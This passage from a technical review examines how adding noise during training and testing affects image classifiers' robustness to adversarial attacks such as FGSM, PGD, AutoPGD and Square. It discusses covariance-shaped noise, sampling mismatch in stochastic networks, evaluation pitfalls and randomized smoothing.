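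Noise with equal energy at all frequencies can therefore teach a network to rely less on high ones. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' heat maps for a network trained on Gaussian noise. The same effect may explain some of the gain in VOneNets, but VOneNets add noise after the Gabor filters, so it affects weights that act on filter outputs instead of pixels.

Noise at test time has a different effect. In the linear model, averaging over noisy copies of an input returns the original score. In a nonlinear model, averaging smooths the output as a function of the input, so it acts as a low-pass filter on the classifier's response rather than on the image. One of the invented classifiers in the first section depended on $\sin(100\pi m)$, where $m$ is the image's mean brightness. Random shifts in brightness with a standard deviation of 0.01 would reduce the average of that sine to less than 1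 per cent of its original amplitude, even though the perturbation that exploits it shifts every pixel equally. A linear classifier with alternating weights would stay exactly as sensitive to high-frequency patterns in the image as before.

### Noise shaped like an attack

The term $w^\top Cw$ also implies that the direction of the noise matters, because noise that is strong in the directions an attacker would use penalises the weights the attacker would exploit. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea, motivated partly by the correlated noise found in the brain.

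They trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST and recorded how much an attack changed the outputs of its second convolutional layer. Then they added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes to that layer, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest on clean images. For comparison, they used noise that matched only the size of the change in each unit, and noise of equal strength in all units. All three types of noise had the same total variance. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 0.16. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square is an attack that uses no gradients.

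| Attack | Full covariance | Matched per unit | Equal strength | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

(The running text gives 55 per cent for AutoPGD at almost the same budget. It gives the same figure for a budget of 0.10, where it fits the other results better.)

Correlations matter here, since the amount of noise is the same in each column except the last. But when the noise was in the first layer, noise matched per unit did better at low and moderate budgets. Preble and colleagues report that adversarial training worked better still, with 74 per cent accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57 per cent for noise with full covariance. They also tested a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The full covariance again improved accuracy under PGD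 at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, using the best noise strength for each.

When Preble and colleagues derived the covariance from images with added Gaussian noise instead of from attacks, the network was about as robust to gradient attacks. At a budget of 0.18, its accuracy under AutoPGD was slightly higher, at 33 per cent compared with 25 per cent. Gaussian noise has the same energy at every spatial frequency, so the covariance must reflect which patterns the network's early layers amplify.

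Covariances from most other kinds of image damage, such as motion blur, gave little or no protection against attacks. Motion blur mainly removes fine detail along one direction, so if the method worked by making the network ignore fine detail in general, noise derived from blurred images might have helped more. This evidence is indirect because Preble and colleagues didn't measure the frequencies of the perturbations or the networks' sensitivity to them.

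### When the attacker draws different samples

A network with internal noise computes a slightly different function on every pass. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) analyses how this affects gradient attacks. The attacker computes a perturbation using one set of random samples, but the network classifies the result using another, so the best direction for the first set is not quite the best for the second.

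For a classifier with linear scores, they derive an exact condition. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct class over a wrong class in the network that makes the prediction, $g$ the gradient of that lead, and $\alpha$ the angle between the perturbation $\delta$ and the direction in which the lead shrinks fastest. The attack fails if, for every wrong class,

$$\frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\alpha} > \|\delta\|.$$

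A perturbation at an angle of 90 degrees or more from the best direction cannot close the lead, whatever its length. With a lead of 1 and a gradient of length 1, a perturbation of length 1.5 flips the label if it points in the best direction. At 60 degrees from that direction, it reduces the lead by only 0.75, so the label stays the same.

Averaging more samples gives the attacker a less random direction and reduces the angle. Däubener and Fischer confirmed this on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. For every kind of random network they tested, accuracy under attack fell as they raised the number of samples per gradient from 1 to 100, and in some cases to 1,000. It also fell with more samples under a 100-step PGD attack.

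Increasing the number of samples for the prediction had little effect. For a CIFAR-10 network with a dropout rate of 0.6, accuracy under attack was 47.2 per cent with one prediction sample and 47.0 per cent with 100. With more samples, the predictions become less random and the angle shrinks, which on its own would make the network easier to attack. But the average of many gradients is also shorter than a single gradient, and on average the two effects cancel.

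A simple model separates the real benefit of averaging from the apparent one. Suppose each sampled network's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a network-specific part of length 3, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. In a space with many dimensions, the network-specific parts are roughly at right angles if they point in random directions. The prediction averages freshly sampled networks, and the attacker has to close a lead of 1.

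| Network and attack | Average shift per unit of perturbation | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed network, its own gradient | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Random networks, 1 sample per gradient | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| Random networks, 10 samples | 0.73 | 1.38 |
| Random networks, 100 samples | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Random networks, unlimited samples | 1 | 1 |

Averaging makes the attack about three times harder here, because the private parts cancel, leaving only the shared part. But an evaluation with one sample per gradient would make it look ten times harder.

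Däubener and Fischer argue that the attacker can never fully overcome the randomness, since the samples used for the prediction remain unknown. This is true of the angle. In the linear model, however, an attacker with unlimited samples can shift the average score by the maximum possible for a perturbation of a given length, but cannot determine the best perturbation for a particular draw.

### Which gains survive a stronger attack

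The blur layer in a network without dropout involves no random samples, so a mismatch between samples can't explain its gain of about two points under FGSM and one and a half under PGD. Such a mismatch might explain the dropout network's extra accuracy under PGD. Feng and colleagues found no such advantage on CIFAR-10 when they averaged 10 dropout samples at each PGD step.

Dapello and colleagues' tests with the noise switched off rule out the problem. Their networks were even more robust when the noise was on during the attack, and for these speech tests the attack averaged eight gradients per step. In the simple model above, eight samples achieve about 69 per cent of the maximum shift in a single step, and further steps use fresh samples. Most of the extra gain may be real, but some of it could disappear if the attack averaged more samples per step.

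Preble and colleagues don't report averaging gradients over the noise, so their accuracies under PGD could be too high. Comparing networks with the same total noise doesn't rule this out, because noise in the directions that matter most to the classifier could also disturb the attacker's gradient most. Accuracy under the Square attack doesn't rule it out either. That attack needs no gradients, but it selects changes by comparing the network's outputs, and noise makes those comparisons unreliable. A test with the noise switched off would show how much the retraining contributes.

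Däubener and Fischer's comparisons used 100 samples per gradient, enough to remove most of the mismatch. Under a one-step attack, the network with a dropout rate of 0.6 was still more accurate than the one with a rate of 0.3 (47.0 compared with 42.8 per cent). The gradient of its averaged prediction was also 16 per cent shorter, so the network was less sensitive to small changes in the input, as well as making it harder for an attacker to find the right direction. These accuracies are far above those that Feng and colleagues found for dropout, but the perturbations were much smaller. Their Euclidean length was 0.3, about a sixth of the length of a perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (if pixels run from 0 to 1).

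Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classified each copy, and combined the answers. They showed that this averaging guarantees the same result under any perturbation below a certain Euclidean length, regardless of the attack that produced it. The guarantee covers coarse perturbations as well as fine ones, so the protection can't come only from filtering out high spatial frequencies.

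Filtering out high frequencies best explains the blur layer's small gain, and probably part of what networks learn when they train with noise. Averaging over noise also protects the classifier by smoothing its response, whatever spatial frequencies the attack uses. The large gains that appear only while the noise is on are the least certain, unless the attacker averaged enough noise samples to find the direction that the random networks share.
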